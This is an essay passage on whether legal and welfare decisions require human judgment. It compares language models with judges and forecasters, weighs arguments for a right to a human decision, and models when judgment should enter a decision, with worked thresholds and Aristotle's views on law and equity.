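All of these formulas need someone to turn a case into a few numbers. A language model can read the file itself, so researchers can now compare people with machines on legal reasoning as well as on prediction. Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o an appeal in a war crimes case that 31 American federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. They varied whether the defendant seemed sympathetic and whether the lower court had followed precedent. Precedent strongly affected the model's rulings and sympathy did not, while the reverse was true of the judges. Law students who had done the same experiment resembled the model, and rewording the instructions did not make the model rule like the judges.

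*Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran's second paper, tested GPT-5 on a choice-of-law question. Two people from the same state have a car crash in another state, and the court must choose which state's law applies. Some participants had to apply a firm rule, which selects the law of the state where the accident happened. Others had to apply a looser standard, which selects the law of the state with the most significant relationship to the dispute. GPT-5 gave the legally correct answer every time, whereas 61 federal judges did so in 52% of cases, according to Computertrends' *AI jako soudce*. Google's Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100%, while the older GPT-4.1 scored 50%.

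The judges' 52% may reflect discretion rather than error. Posner and Saran point out that a standard leaves room for it, so a judge who departs from the textbook answer may be avoiding a result she thinks unjust. Computertrends reports their argument that this apparent weakness of human judges is really a strength. In an April 2026 lecture, described in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner said that law students apply the law as rigidly as the models do and asked who would want them as judges.

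This defence fits the war crimes case better than the car crash. Judges who saw the crash case weren't swayed by sympathy for either party, and they missed the textbook answer even under the firm rule, which left them little discretion. *OpenAI GPT-5 surpasse les juges fédéraux dans une expérience de raisonnement juridique*, a French account of the paper, adds that the experiment didn't separate the kind of doctrine from the outcome it favoured. The firm rule always favoured the place of the accident and the loose standard always favoured the parties' home state, so a judge who simply preferred one of these outcomes would seem to be responding to the kind of doctrine. A score near 50% can't show whether the judges' departures from the textbook answer were wise or careless. GPT-4.1 scored about the same, and its score isn't taken as a sign of superior wisdom.

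The judges' flexibility in the war crimes case wasn't obviously a virtue either. A defendant's appealing character may be a good reason to shorten his sentence, but it has little to do with whether the lower court got the law right. When judges let it affect that decision anyway, they put less likeable defendants at a disadvantage.

Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, offer stronger evidence that rigidity can be a defect. They collected about 50,000 decisions from laypeople, legal professionals and three models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) in cases where the rule and the fair result conflicted. People tried to give some weight to both. The models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law, and ignored the law when told to do justice. A judge facing Fuller's memorial truck needs to consider the rule and its purpose together, and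 these models didn't. Newer systems have since replaced them, and *JusticeAxis* (2026) tests more recent models for excessive rigidity and for discretion without legal grounds. Claude Sonnet 5 was too rigid in about 12% of cases and ungrounded in 4%. Gemma 4 31B, a smaller model, was too rigid in 20% and ungrounded in 45%. Stronger models seem to make fewer mistakes of both kinds, and those they still make are more often from rigidity.

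Not all legal judgment involves such a conflict. Courts often ask whether somebody acted reasonably, which sounds like a question for ordinary people. Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026), in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, put 25 questions of this type to people and to 26 models, and the models' answers generally tracked the people's. In a blind comparison by Salinas and colleagues (2026), 16 law professors preferred models' answers to students' questions over answers by other professors, and flagged 3.53% of the models' answers as harmful, compared with 12.06% of the professors'. But explaining contract law to a student is a different task from deciding a dispute, and polished writing can hide legal errors. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) reports that Polish judges found what they called cardinal errors when they marked several models' attempts at an exam for the country's procurement appeals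 chamber, and that one answer looked legitimate until they read it carefully.

Sentences can't be checked against a known correct answer. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) used the judges' average sentence as a benchmark, and every model came closer to it than the judges themselves did. This suggests that models sentence more consistently, but it is weaker evidence for the paper's suggestion that they can sentence more accurately. If the judges as a group were too harsh on burglars, a model that matched their average would be too harsh on burglars every time and still score highly.

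### Forecasting contests

Forecasting contests avoid many of these difficulties. Everyone answers the same questions, such as whether a government will fall by June, and the outcome becomes known whatever they predict. Many of the questions concern one-off events of the kind Knight called uncertain, where there are few past cases on which to base a formula and human judgment ought to do well.

In a forecasting tournament that the American government funded in the 2010s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock and his colleagues identified "superforecasters", who beat other participants year after year. Angelova and colleagues compare them to the best bail judges, because both were unusually good at telling signals from noise.

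Karger and colleagues began to test language models against such people in *ForecastBench* (2024). They used the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25. At first, superforecasters clearly beat the best model. By October 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the contest, superforecasters scored 0.081 and the best model 0.101, and models were already ahead of the general public. The institute estimated that if the trend continued, models would catch up with superforecasters around November 2026, give or take a year or so. Superforecasters are also a tiny and carefully selected group, and an ordinary official who forecasts how a case will turn out is more like the general public.

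### Which outcome, and which mistakes?

In all of these comparisons, someone first has to decide what counts as a correct answer, and that choice can matter more than who predicts better. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers, Vogeli and colleagues, 2019) examined software that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. The software predicted future medical costs well, but hospitals spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so it ranked Black patients as less in need. Predicting cost more accurately would not have helped, and someone had to notice that cost was the wrong thing to predict. There is a similar doubt about the measure used in the bail study, since arrests depend partly on whom the police watch.

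Accuracy also leaves open how to weigh one mistake against another. Suppose a model gives a probability $p$ that a benefit claim is invalid. Let $L_{\text{pay}}$ be the loss from paying an invalid claim and $L_{\text{refuse}}$ the loss from refusing a valid one. The office does less harm on average by refusing when

$$p\,L_{\text{pay}} > (1-p)\,L_{\text{refuse}}, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > \frac{L_{\text{refuse}}}{L_{\text{refuse}}+L_{\text{pay}}}$$

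A benefits office that considers the two mistakes equally bad should refuse any claim whose probability of being invalid is above 0.5. If a second office considers leaving a family without rent money four times as bad as overpaying one, its threshold should be 0.8. With the same model and the same accuracy, the first office would refuse a claim with a probability of 0.7 and the second would pay it. Doctors using the diagnostic rules face the same choice, between missing an illness and treating people who don't have it.

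Dawes discussed a decision that depended almost entirely on values. The Denver police wanted a new bullet, and the city was arguing about which one. Ballistics experts could measure how well each bullet stopped a suspect, how badly it injured him and how much it endangered bystanders. They had no special authority on how much each of these should count, and the solution Dawes described counted them equally. No later event could show the people of Denver that they had weighed a suspect's injuries correctly against a bystander's safety, whereas an equal weighting of test scores and grades can be checked when the students graduate.

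## Do people have a moral claim to be judged by a human?

Suppose the welfare office buys a program that makes as few mistakes as its best caseworker and weighs overpayments against wrongful refusals exactly as the legislature wants. If the program refuses the shift worker's claim for housing benefit, she can't complain that a person would have done better. If she objects that no person judged her, she must rely on the legitimacy version of the necessity claim, which holds that the office owed her a human decision-maker.

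Many governments have endorsed a right to be judged by a human. *The right to human decision* (2026), a paper listed at the machine-learning conference ICML, names the African Union, Canada, China, the European Union, the United Arab Emirates, the United States and Uruguay. It distinguishes three forms the right could take: a right to contest a machine's decision before a human reviewer, a right to opt out and have a human decide instead, and a legal ban on machines making some kinds of decision.

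The claimant chooses whether to contest a decision or opt out, so arguments about what an office owes her can support both options. A ban needs a further reason, because it applies even to a claimant who would prefer a machine. People often fail to separate these demands. *Data Justice in Practice* (2022), a guide for software developers, lists a right to have a person review an AI system's decision alongside a right to choose contact with a human rather than a robot. A receptionist with no say in the decision could satisfy the second right.

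Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, is the most thorough sceptic of a right to be judged by a human. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), he considers decisions in which the state gives people benefits or coerces them, and finds no general justification for such a right.

### Dignity and being heard

People often say that an automatic refusal violates human dignity. *Personal Data as a Human Right* (2026), for example, appeals to dignity when it demands that humans keep the final say over decisions on credit, health care, employment, criminal justice and essential services, or at least the power to review them. But Huq cites a survey that found American Supreme Court justices using "dignity" in five senses, among them liberty, equality and the status of institutions. He thinks the word is useless until a fuller moral theory defines it.

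The claim to be judged by a human can be understood as a claim to a hearing. An authority that decides something important about a person owes her the chance to explain her side to someone who can understand it and change the outcome because of it. A program can store what she types but doesn't understand it, so only a person can give her a hearing.

Huq doubts that courts value participation for its own sake. Criminal defendants in America have a right to a lawyer, but he reads this mainly as a right to choose who will speak for them, and those who represent themselves must follow strict formal rules. He also doubts that people treat claimants with more dignity than machines do. In an overloaded office, a powerful stranger goes through a claimant's failings, ranks her quickly and may dislike her, while a machine is at least impersonal. Huq suspects that people want a human to decide partly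 because they are used to it, and that our children may find automatic decisions ordinary.

In *A Right to a Better Decision*, Cary Coglianese (2024), a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, reports that eBay offers buyers and sellers an automated tool for settling disputes, and that customers who have needed it are more inclined to return than those who never had a dispute. But eBay's customers are usually arguing about a purchase and can shop elsewhere, while the shift worker may lose her flat and can't take her claim to another welfare office.

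These objections work well against the idea that people feel better when a human judges them, but less well against the idea that an office owes claimants a hearing. A caseworker who sneers at the shift worker and ignores her explanation hasn't given her a hearing, so her complaint is that the office failed to respect her right to one.

However, the premise that a program can't hear a claimant has become harder to defend. If a program responds to her explanation as a caseworker would, it may improve accuracy as much as a human hearing does. The process would still lack a relationship between two people who have duties to each other. A caseworker who ignores the explanation has wronged the claimant and should apologise, whereas a program that ignores it should be repaired. A claimant who values that relationship loses something even when the program is excellent, though others might reasonably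 give it up to be paid sooner. The argument therefore supports a right to contest or opt out of automated decisions better than it supports a ban on them.

A hearing normally ends with the official giving reasons for the decision. *The Case Against Explainability* (2023) argues that giving reasons respects the autonomy of the person judged, but that its main purpose in law is to restrain the official, who worries about her reputation, her colleagues' approval and what will happen on review. A program has no reputation to lose, so requiring it to give reasons wouldn't restrain it in the same way. Huq points out that officials often give no reasons either, as when police stop people in the street or the Supreme Court turns down appeals. He adds that a program's designers do have reasons, which they build in when they choose its aims and data. But their reasons for including income in the model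 don't explain to the shift worker why the office disbelieved her payslips.

### Individual justice

Binns (2022) argues in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops* that only human judgment can properly serve individual justice. This is the principle, assumed by many critics of automation, that an authority should assess each case on its own merits, without comparing it with earlier cases or generalising from them. A model trained on past claims generalises from them. It scores the shift worker according to how claims like hers turned out, so even an accurate score reflects what other people did.

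But caseworkers generalise too. One who distrusts payslips from a certain employer is relying on earlier claims, and Huq, citing the legal theorist Frederick Schauer, argues that even good judgment often rests on sound generalisations. A program can also consider individual facts, since its designers can let it read every document a caseworker would.

Huq finds a narrower version of the argument more plausible. It uses the philosopher Martin Smith's example of a laptop that shows a blue screen nine-tenths of the time. The owner, who is out, believes the screen is blue because it usually is. A friend walks past and believes it is blue because it looks blue to her. If the screen was another colour, the owner was just unlucky, but something must have gone wrong with the friend's eyesight, because her belief, unlike the owner's, depended on what was on the screen at that moment.

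This difference matters when officials hold people responsible for what they have done. Suppose nine in ten claimants with a certain profile hide income, and the office fines everyone who fits the profile. The honest claimant pays the same fine as the others, so the fines don't deter anyone with that profile from hiding income. Huq accepts this but replies that deterrence is the state's concern and not the claimant's, and that governments mostly use machine learning to predict. The first part of this reply is weak, because an honest claimant who is fined for other people's dishonesty surely has a complaint of her own. But she needs evidence about herself, which a program could provide by checking her bank statements.

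Binns's claim is strongest in cases where someone has to notice that a fact matters even though it has never mattered before. But if individual justice means that officials may not compare cases, two women with the same wages and the same explanation could get different decisions, and neither could cite the other's case in her appeal.

Legal systems try to combine the two ideals, and automation may change the balance. In *Developing Artificially Intelligent Justice*, Re and Solow-Niederman (2019) contrast "equitable justice", which relies on discretionary moral judgment, with "codified justice", which puts standardisation first. They expect AI in the courts to encourage a turn towards codified justice and to benefit from it. Fewer people might then miss individual justice, but they could still have lost something valuable. This is also a problem for Huq's remark about our children, since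 people can get used to bad arrangements as well as good ones.

### A judge who could stand in the dock

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, expect arguments from human accuracy to weaken as machines improve, so they look for one that would survive. Applied to a criminal trial, it goes roughly like this:

1. In a democracy, those who judge others must be open to the same kind of judgment themselves.
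2. A juror meets this condition because she could one day be on trial under the same law.
3. A machine doesn't meet it, because it can't stand trial or go to prison.
4. Therefore a machine shouldn't take the juror's place, however accurate it is.

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson call the condition role-reversibility. A juror who knows that she could be in the defendant's position judges him as an equal, so the verdict is one that citizens impose on themselves. The two writers would accept robot jurors if there were also robot defendants. They consider role-reversibility one of the best reasons to keep juries, though they don't claim that juries arose because of it.

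The possibility of a judge and a claimant swapping places is often rather theoretical. A well-paid judge with a job for life is unlikely ever to need housing benefit. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson ask only that the two could swap places in a meaningful sense, but the looser that sense is, the less reason there is to expect the judge to see herself in the claimant.

Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023) raises a deeper objection in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*. He agrees that democracies need role-reversibility while their judges are human, but he thinks the requirement serves ends that AI judges might achieve another way. One end might be to stop judges from imposing on others what they would not accept themselves. A machine has no comforts to protect, so it may not need this check. The citizens who choose the machine would still be subject to its rulings.

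Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023), in *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, later gave a more specific reason for keeping human judges. They argue that role-reversibility makes mercy easier, and that mercy is central to a humane legal system and impossible to automate even in principle. If a program shortened the sentence of, say, every defendant with a dying parent, it would be applying a rule of leniency, and each of those defendants could demand the shorter sentence. A judge who shows mercy instead gives up a punishment that she is entitled to impose.

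Huq had already considered mercy and found it a poor basis for a right, because nobody is entitled to it. This is a good objection to an individual right to mercy, but perhaps a state should still keep someone in office who can grant it. No prisoner has a right to a pardon, yet a country that abolished pardons would take away something prisoners could reasonably hope for. If mercy justifies keeping human judges, it does so because good institutions allow for mercy, and this matters much more in a criminal court than in an office that applies an income limit.

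### Acting for the right reasons

*Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (Purves, Jenkins and Strawser, 2015) presents two objections to autonomous weapons that also apply elsewhere. The first is that nobody can reduce moral judgment to a list of instructions, so a machine that follows instructions will make moral mistakes. This objection depends on how the machine works and is partly a prediction about its performance. The second is that even a machine that always did the right thing wouldn't do it for the right reasons, because it has no grasp of moral reasons.

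To support this, they imagine a racist who longs to kill members of a certain ethnic group. His country then fights a just war against an army made up mostly of that group. He enlists and kills only soldiers whom the laws of war allow him to kill. Nobody could fault his choice of targets, but something still seems wrong with sending him when a soldier with decent motives is available. If so, an action's moral quality depends partly on the reasons behind it. Similarly, a caseworker might refuse only invalid claims but enjoy every refusal because she despises the poor.

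An obvious objection is that acting for terrible reasons, as the racist soldier does, is different from acting for no reasons, as a machine does. Many people would rather face a machine than the racist soldier or the spiteful caseworker. A defender of the argument could instead compare the machine to a soldier who feels nothing and obeys the rules only because he was told to. He is more like a machine, and sending him may still seem second best. But the intuition against sending him is much weaker, and a small moral defect could easily be worth accepting if the machine made fewer mistakes. The argument gives a reason to prefer a person when other things are equal, which is rarely the case.

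The argument may also count against some human decision-makers. An abstract on OxTalks, Oxford University's events listing, considers basing a right to a human decision on the wish to be judged by an agent who can grasp and explain moral reasons. It cautions that justifying such a right may commit us to more than we expected. A bored caseworker, like a machine, isn't responding to moral reasons, so her decision would fail to satisfy that right too. Defenders can answer that she is at least capable of responding to them, and that a claimant or a supervisor can demand that she do so.

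### Someone to answer for the harm

Andreas Matthias introduced the idea of a responsibility gap in a 2004 paper of that name. People are normally responsible for what a machine does if they can control it and predict its behaviour. A machine that learns from experience may behave in ways that neither its maker nor its operator could have predicted. Matthias concluded that it would be unfair to hold either of them responsible, and that society must give up such machines or accept that nobody will be responsible for some of the harm they do.

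Robert Sparrow applied the idea to war in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagined an autonomous weapon that deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered. Its programmers may have warned the army that it would sometimes choose wrongly, the commander who sent it didn't choose the target, and the machine can't be punished because it can't suffer. Sparrow argued that fighting justly requires someone who can properly be held responsible for such deaths, and that armies therefore shouldn't use the weapon.

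The responsibility gap is easy to exaggerate. Someone who releases a tiger in a park is responsible for the injuries even though she couldn't predict whom it would bite, because she knew it was unpredictable. A director who lets an untested program refuse benefits is responsible in much the same way. Human decisions can also cause harm for which nobody is to blame, as when a careful caseworker relies on a convincing forgery. The difficult case is a mistake that we would blame a person for making, but that was made by a system everyone had tested and used with reasonable care.

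In such a case the law can still make the office pay. But a claimant may also want someone to accept blame for wronging her. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* suggests narrowing the gap by building military robots that can interpret human blame and respond to it appropriately. This would be useful if it made robots behave better. But a robot that improves when people blame it may no more deserve the blame than a dog does.

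Putting a person in the process doesn't automatically close the responsibility gap. A supervisor who signs refusals without seeing the payslips has little control over the mistakes she approves, so by Matthias's standard it is unfair to blame her for them. Responsibility depends on control and knowledge, and the people who set up a system may have more of both than the person who approves its output. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven develop this idea with two conditions. "Tracking" connects a system's behaviour to human reasons, and "tracing" connects it to someone who understands the system's role.

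### A better decision instead of a human one

Huq groups the possible justifications for a right to a human decision under four headings: accuracy across the whole population, the interests of the person judged, the way the state reaches its decision, and wider effects on society. The arguments based on participation, reasons and individual treatment fall under the second and third, and he rejects them for the reasons already given. His remaining objections depend on looking at every case a system handles rather than at a single mistake.

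An automated background check wrongly flagged Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman whose story the data scientist Cathy O'Neil tells. Taylor was refused federal housing assistance until a conscientious official looked into the result. Her case seems to show that everyone in her position should have access to such an official. Huq replies that the law already tolerates some errors, since even the criminal standard of proof allows some innocent people to be convicted. He argues that a mistaken result isn't a wrong in itself, and that the important question is whether the system that produced it was flawed.

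Huq also thinks human review often adds mistakes. In 2005 the Supreme Court made the federal sentencing guidelines advisory, which gave judges more freedom to depart from what was in effect a simple algorithm. Differences between judges then grew sharply, and some studies found that racial disparities grew too. Letting people appeal only against refusals wouldn't avoid the problem. Some claimants whom the program had rightly refused would appeal and win, and whether someone appeals might depend more on wealth or education than on the strength of their case. If only a fixed list of facts is legally relevant, a claimant's new information may not matter. And if the program is leaving out something relevant, Huq would rather correct the program for everyone.

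Whether review is worthwhile also depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Suppose a program refuses 1,000 claims, 50 of them wrongly, and 200 claimants appeal, including 25 of the 50 who were wrongly refused. A reviewer overturns 20 of those 25 wrongful refusals, but also 35 of the 175 correct ones, so review removes 20 mistakes and adds 35. If the office considers both kinds of mistake equally bad, it should abolish review. But if it considers a wrongful refusal four times as bad as an overpayment, review prevents 80 units of harm and causes 35.

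As for wider effects, Huq agrees that requiring a human can usefully slow the use of state power, for instance in drone strikes. He also takes seriously worries that officials will trust machines too much and that automation will make governments and large companies stronger. Human discretion may also help the law adapt. But he doubts that scattered individuals with a right to a human decision could do much to address these issues. He finds regular audits or direct limits on concentrated power more promising.

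Huq instead proposes a right to a well-calibrated machine decision. At a minimum, the tool shouldn't rely on flawed training data and should meet the usual standards of its industry. He also wants it to respect due process, privacy and equality. This is broader than the statistical meaning of "well-calibrated", which is that about 70% of the claims a model rates as 70% likely to be invalid turn out to be invalid. He presents the proposal as tentative and leaves many details open.

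Huq's proposal would still require human judgment. He would keep machines out of decisions that have an ethical component, and those where officials have too little data or can't measure what they want to predict, as some critics say of teaching quality. He also notes that the most common measures of false positives can't all be equal across groups at once. Someone must therefore decide which measure matters most. A well-calibrated machine decision thus depends on human judgment before the system is used, though it may need none in individual cases.

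Coglianese develops this into a right to a better decision, whether a person or a machine makes it. If machines do better in the ways that matter, he thinks that is, at first sight, a reason against any right to a worse human decision. He thinks people may one day demand machine decisions as a right, especially where they now wait years for an official to decide. Refusing good machines does have drawbacks. Huq describes how Flint, Michigan, gave up a very effective tool for finding defective water pipes after pressure from residents, and went back to human choices that found far fewer.

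Finding pipes is a good example for Coglianese because it involves no one who is owed a hearing. When a decision is about a person, someone who holds the legitimacy version will say that being heard, or being judged by an equal, is part of what makes the decision better. Coglianese's formula doesn't settle that disagreement. It also doesn't say what the shift worker may demand when a good system makes a mistake about her. An audit might improve future decisions without helping her pay this month's rent.

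Lawmakers have meanwhile continued to create a right to be judged by a human. Shany (2023) argues in *From digital rights to international human rights* that it is well on its way to becoming a human right, which would make it universal and inalienable and oblige states to protect it. He traces it from a French statute of 1978 through Article 22 of the EU's data-protection regulation to a Chinese statute and treaties in Europe and Africa. He also finds that its supporters raise moral concerns like those behind older human rights, such as fears of arbitrary power, discrimination and decisions made without empathy.

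Shany acknowledges that the content of the right is unsettled, since it could be a ban, an opt-out or an appeal. The international agreement he describes is therefore partly about the right's name rather than its content. The spread of the right doesn't show that it is justified, though it counts against dismissing it as one region's preference. Farooqui (2026), in *A Procedural Right to a Human Judge*, defends a narrower right that would protect fair trials.

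Jeremias Adams-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, reviews motivations for the right ranging from accuracy to dignity and concludes that it has "failed on all counts". He still looks for ways to involve people before, after and above the loop. He wants the law to foster human agency by other means, with mechanisms for framing and contesting automated decisions. His conclusion is compatible with much of what Shany reports, because many countries can adopt a right in law without it achieving what its supporters hoped for.

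### When would the person have to act?

Huq argues that a right to a human decision must specify when the human is involved. People design every machine-learning system, select its data and keep it running, so every system would already satisfy a right to some human involvement. To add anything, the right must require a person to judge after the machine has classified the individual. Only some of the moral arguments support that requirement.

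Being heard does. The legislators who wrote the benefit law couldn't hear the shift worker, because she hadn't applied yet. Someone must consider her account after she has given it and while it can still make a difference. If $t$ is the time at which that person judges, then

$$t_{\text{account}} \le t < t_{\text{too late}}$$

The caseworker, the supervisor on final review and the appeal tribunal might each hear the person in time. How much time they have depends on the harm. A benefits office can repay missed benefits months later, but it can't return a flat that the landlord has let to someone else. The hearing can therefore come at any of these stages, as long as it comes before the harm is irreversible and whoever listens has the power to change the result.

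The other arguments differ in how early a person could satisfy them, and in whether an appeal would be enough.

| Argument | Earliest point at which a person could satisfy it | Would a human appeal be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Being heard | When the claimant has given her account | Yes, if it can still prevent or undo the harm |
| Individual justice | When the facts of the case are known | Yes, on the same condition |
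| Role-reversibility | When someone gives the verdict | Perhaps, if the appeal judges decide the case afresh |
| Mercy | When it is clear what the person did and what the law prescribes | Yes, as with a pardon |
| Right reasons | At the choice, unless the lawmakers' reasons count | No, because the machine has already acted |
| Responsibility | When someone adopts the system | No, because the tribunal didn't cause the harm |

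The entry for right reasons depends on who is acting when someone is refused the benefit. If the legislature is acting through the program, as it might through a printed table, its reasons for limiting the benefit may be enough. If the program's choice is a separate action, a person has to make that choice instead.

Responsibility depends least on a person reviewing the individual case. A director who tests the program, learns where it fails, limits its use and publicly agrees to answer for its mistakes may be a fair person to hold responsible, even if she never sees the shift worker's file or approves any refusal herself. She would also need to keep monitoring the program and be able to stop it.

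## Must judgment be exercised at the moment of choice?

A decision that needs human judgment doesn't necessarily need it at the moment of choice. A claimant whose claim is refused may want a hearing, and a critic may want someone to hold responsible. These may require people at different stages, and neither the claimant nor the critic has to insist that a person approve the refusal just before it is sent. Yet people who want a human involved often ask for that final approval.

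### Judgment somewhere, or judgment at the end

The argument against this assumption has four steps:

1. An outcome reflects human judgment when it depends on how people weighed the ends and reasons at stake. If they had weighed them differently, the outcome might have been different.
2. The outcome can depend on such weighing through the aims of a policy, its rules, the limits on a system, the decision on the individual case, or an appeal.
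3. People want human judgment for several purposes, and judgment at different stages serves different purposes.
4. A decision can therefore have all the human judgment it needs even if nobody judges at the moment of choice.

The conclusion contradicts the fixed-stage claim, which requires a person to judge at the same stage in every decision, but not the necessity claim. Someone who accepts only the necessity claim can ask for judgment at the interview in an application for benefits and at the design stage for a car's automatic brake.

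The first step requires more than human involvement. The letter in *Pintarich* depended on what Celantano typed, but he hadn't weighed whether to waive the interest, so the waiver didn't reflect his judgment. Huq pointed out that people build every machine-learning system, but an engineer who picks a file format isn't weighing a claimant's rent against public money. The first step also can't require that one person's weighing made the difference. If three tribunal members all vote to grant an appeal, any one of them could have voted the other way without changing the result, because it depends on what they concluded together.

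The claim that judgment must be exercised at the moment of choice can't guide a welfare office in where to place people if every act of judgment counts as a moment of choice. A defender might reply that people do choose whenever they weigh reasons, and Simon's remark that each phase can count as a decision in its own right supports this. But then the manager who once set the threshold for refusals made the real choice, and an office that automated all its refusals would satisfy the claim.

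### Aristotle on lawmakers and judges

The disagreement about when to judge goes back at least to Aristotle. In his *Rhetoric*, he argued that well-drawn laws should settle as many points as they can and leave few to judges. He gave three reasons. A few sensible lawmakers are easier to find than many sensible judges. Lawmakers also have more time to deliberate than courts, which decide at short notice. The most important reason, in his view, was that lawmakers deal with future cases in general, whereas jurors have particular people in front of them and may let friendship, hatred or self-interest cloud their view. He still left questions of fact to judges, because lawmakers cannot foresee the facts of each case.

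These reasons apply only partly to people who set up software. A manager who chooses a threshold for all claimants can't easily favour a friend, and she won't be swayed by a sympathetic defendant, as the federal judges in the war crimes experiment were. But nobody appointed her for her wisdom, and she may have spent only an afternoon on the question. Aristotle preferred lawmakers who had thought carefully, so his preference doesn't extend to everyone who decides in advance.

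The case for later judgment comes from Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics*. Laws are written in general terms, and some cases don't fit them. Aristotle attributed this to the nature of practical affairs, not to the law or the lawmaker. In such a case, he thought a judge should correct the law by working out "what the legislator himself would have said had he been present", and he called this correction equity. He compared a decree for a particular occasion to the lead ruler used by builders in Lesbos, which bent to fit each stone. He also thought it equitable to take less than one's due, even when the law entitles one to more. A welfare office would do this if, long after choosing to pay a poor claimant, it let her keep an overpayment.

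The two passages are compatible, since general judgment can handle ordinary cases and equity can handle the rest. But someone must recognise when a law gives the wrong result. If judges may depart from the law whenever a case seems special to them, friendship and hatred can influence them again. The clinicians who saw too many exceptions to a good formula had a similar weakness.

### Judging before or after a prediction

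Aristotle's lawmaker judges without knowing the facts of the case, while his judge decides knowing them. A model in *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2019) helps to compare the two positions. The paper defines judgment narrowly, as working out how good or bad each action would be in each situation. For an action $x$ and a situation $\theta$, judgment reveals the payoff $u(x,\theta)$, while prediction provides information about $\theta$. One of the paper's examples is a bank that must approve or refuse a card payment. If the bank knew the payment was fraudulent, it would refuse. When it is unsure, it also needs to know how much it loses by refusing an honest customer and by approving a fraud, and a better fraud detector can't supply those figures.

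In a simple version of the model, a welfare office can ask a claimant for more papers, which is always worth 60, or pay her at once, which is worth either 100 or 0. She is in one of two situations: her hours vary, or she has changed jobs. Until the office has thought about a situation, it considers 100 and 0 equally likely there. Paying at once is therefore worth 50 on average, and the office asks for papers. A perfect prediction of her situation changes nothing by itself, because the office still doesn't know what paying at once would be worth in that situation. Once it has worked this out, it can pay if the answer is 100 and ask for papers if it is 0, which is worth

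$$\tfrac12 \times 100 + \tfrac12 \times 60 = 80$$

on average.

But thinking takes time. Suppose the delay from thinking through one situation reduces the value by a tenth. If the prediction comes first, the office thinks only about the situation the claimant is in, and expects $0.9 \times 80 = 72$. If judgment comes first, the office has to think about both situations, though only one will arise, and expects $0.9^2 \times 80 = 64.8$. Either order is better than always asking for papers.

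Judging second wins here because the basic model assumes that what the office learns is useless once the decision is over. A real office can write its conclusions down and apply them to the next ten thousand claims. Agrawal and colleagues allow for this when they turn to automation, which they describe as encoding judgment in a machine's behaviour. They speculate that the work might then divide according to how common a situation is. People already know the best action in frequent situations and can program it. In less common ones, the machine identifies the situation and a person judges. In the rarest, no prediction is precise enough to make judgment worthwhile, so the machine follows a default. If 70% of claims are frequent, 20% less common and 10% rare, the figures above give an average value of

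$$0.7 \times 80 + 0.2 \times 72 + 0.1 \times 60 = 76.4$$

If a person instead judged every predictable claim after the prediction, the average would be 70.8. An office that used judgment at two different stages would therefore do better than one that always used it at the later stage.

The model assumes without proof that only people can work out payoffs. It also applies a default to the rarest cases, which include many of those for which Aristotle wanted equity. That is reasonable only if a mistake in a rare case does about as much harm as a mistake in any other.

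### A threshold and a case nobody foresaw

In a benefit decision, the payoffs are the losses from the two mistakes the office can make. If a wrongful refusal is a loss of 400 and a wrongful payment a loss of 100, the threshold for refusing a claim is 0.8, as before. If legislators came to believe that the loss from a wrongful refusal was 900, the threshold would rise to 0.9, and the office would pay the claims between 0.8 and 0.9 that it used to refuse. Nobody would have looked at those claimants' files, but the payments would still depend on how the legislators weighed hardship against public money.

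Suppose the model gives a man's claim a 0.85 probability of being invalid. He is looking after his sister's two children, and if he loses the benefit, he will lose the flat and the children will go into care. The people who set the threshold never considered this situation. If they had, they would have set the cost of wrongly refusing him at 4,000. The average cost of paying him is still $0.85 \times 100 = 85$, but the average cost of refusing him is $0.15 \times 4{,}000 = 600$.

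| Cost of a wrongful refusal | Threshold | Expected cost of refusing | Expected cost of paying | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.8 | 60 | 85 | Refuse |
| 900 | 0.9 | 135 | 85 | Pay |
| 4,000 | About 0.976 | 600 | 85 | Pay |

The original threshold is right for most people with his score but badly wrong for him. The mistake is in how the threshold weighs the outcomes for him, not in the prediction, since 85% of claims like his may well be invalid. The office could therefore test its model for years without discovering the mistake.

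Someone who judges his case can correct the mistake only if she knows about the children. A caseworker who interviews him might learn about them, and so might a tribunal. The supervisor on final review sees a score of 0.85 and a threshold of 0.8, and has good reason to approve the refusal.

Whether the office should have someone read every file depends on how common such cases are. Paying this man saves 515 on average. If one refusal in a thousand resembles his, a reader who caught every such case would save about half a unit per refusal. If reading a file costs 5 units, the office would spend nearly ten times what it saves, even before counting any correct refusals the reader reversed. A question on the form about who else depends on the home could find most of these people at lower cost. The manager could then set a higher threshold for households with children, turning a judgment about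 one man into a rule for others like him.

### When to count the votes

So far, the stage at which judgment is exercised has affected what the judge knows and how much effort judging takes. In a group, it can also affect the result, even when each member's knowledge and opinions stay the same. The tribunal that voted on each condition separately reached a conclusion that none of its members held. *Judgment Aggregation* (Grossi and Pigozzi, 2012) describes the original legal example, which is simpler. Three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breaking a contract. He is liable if and only if there was a valid contract and he breached it.

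| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First judge | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second judge | Yes | No | No |
| Third judge | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

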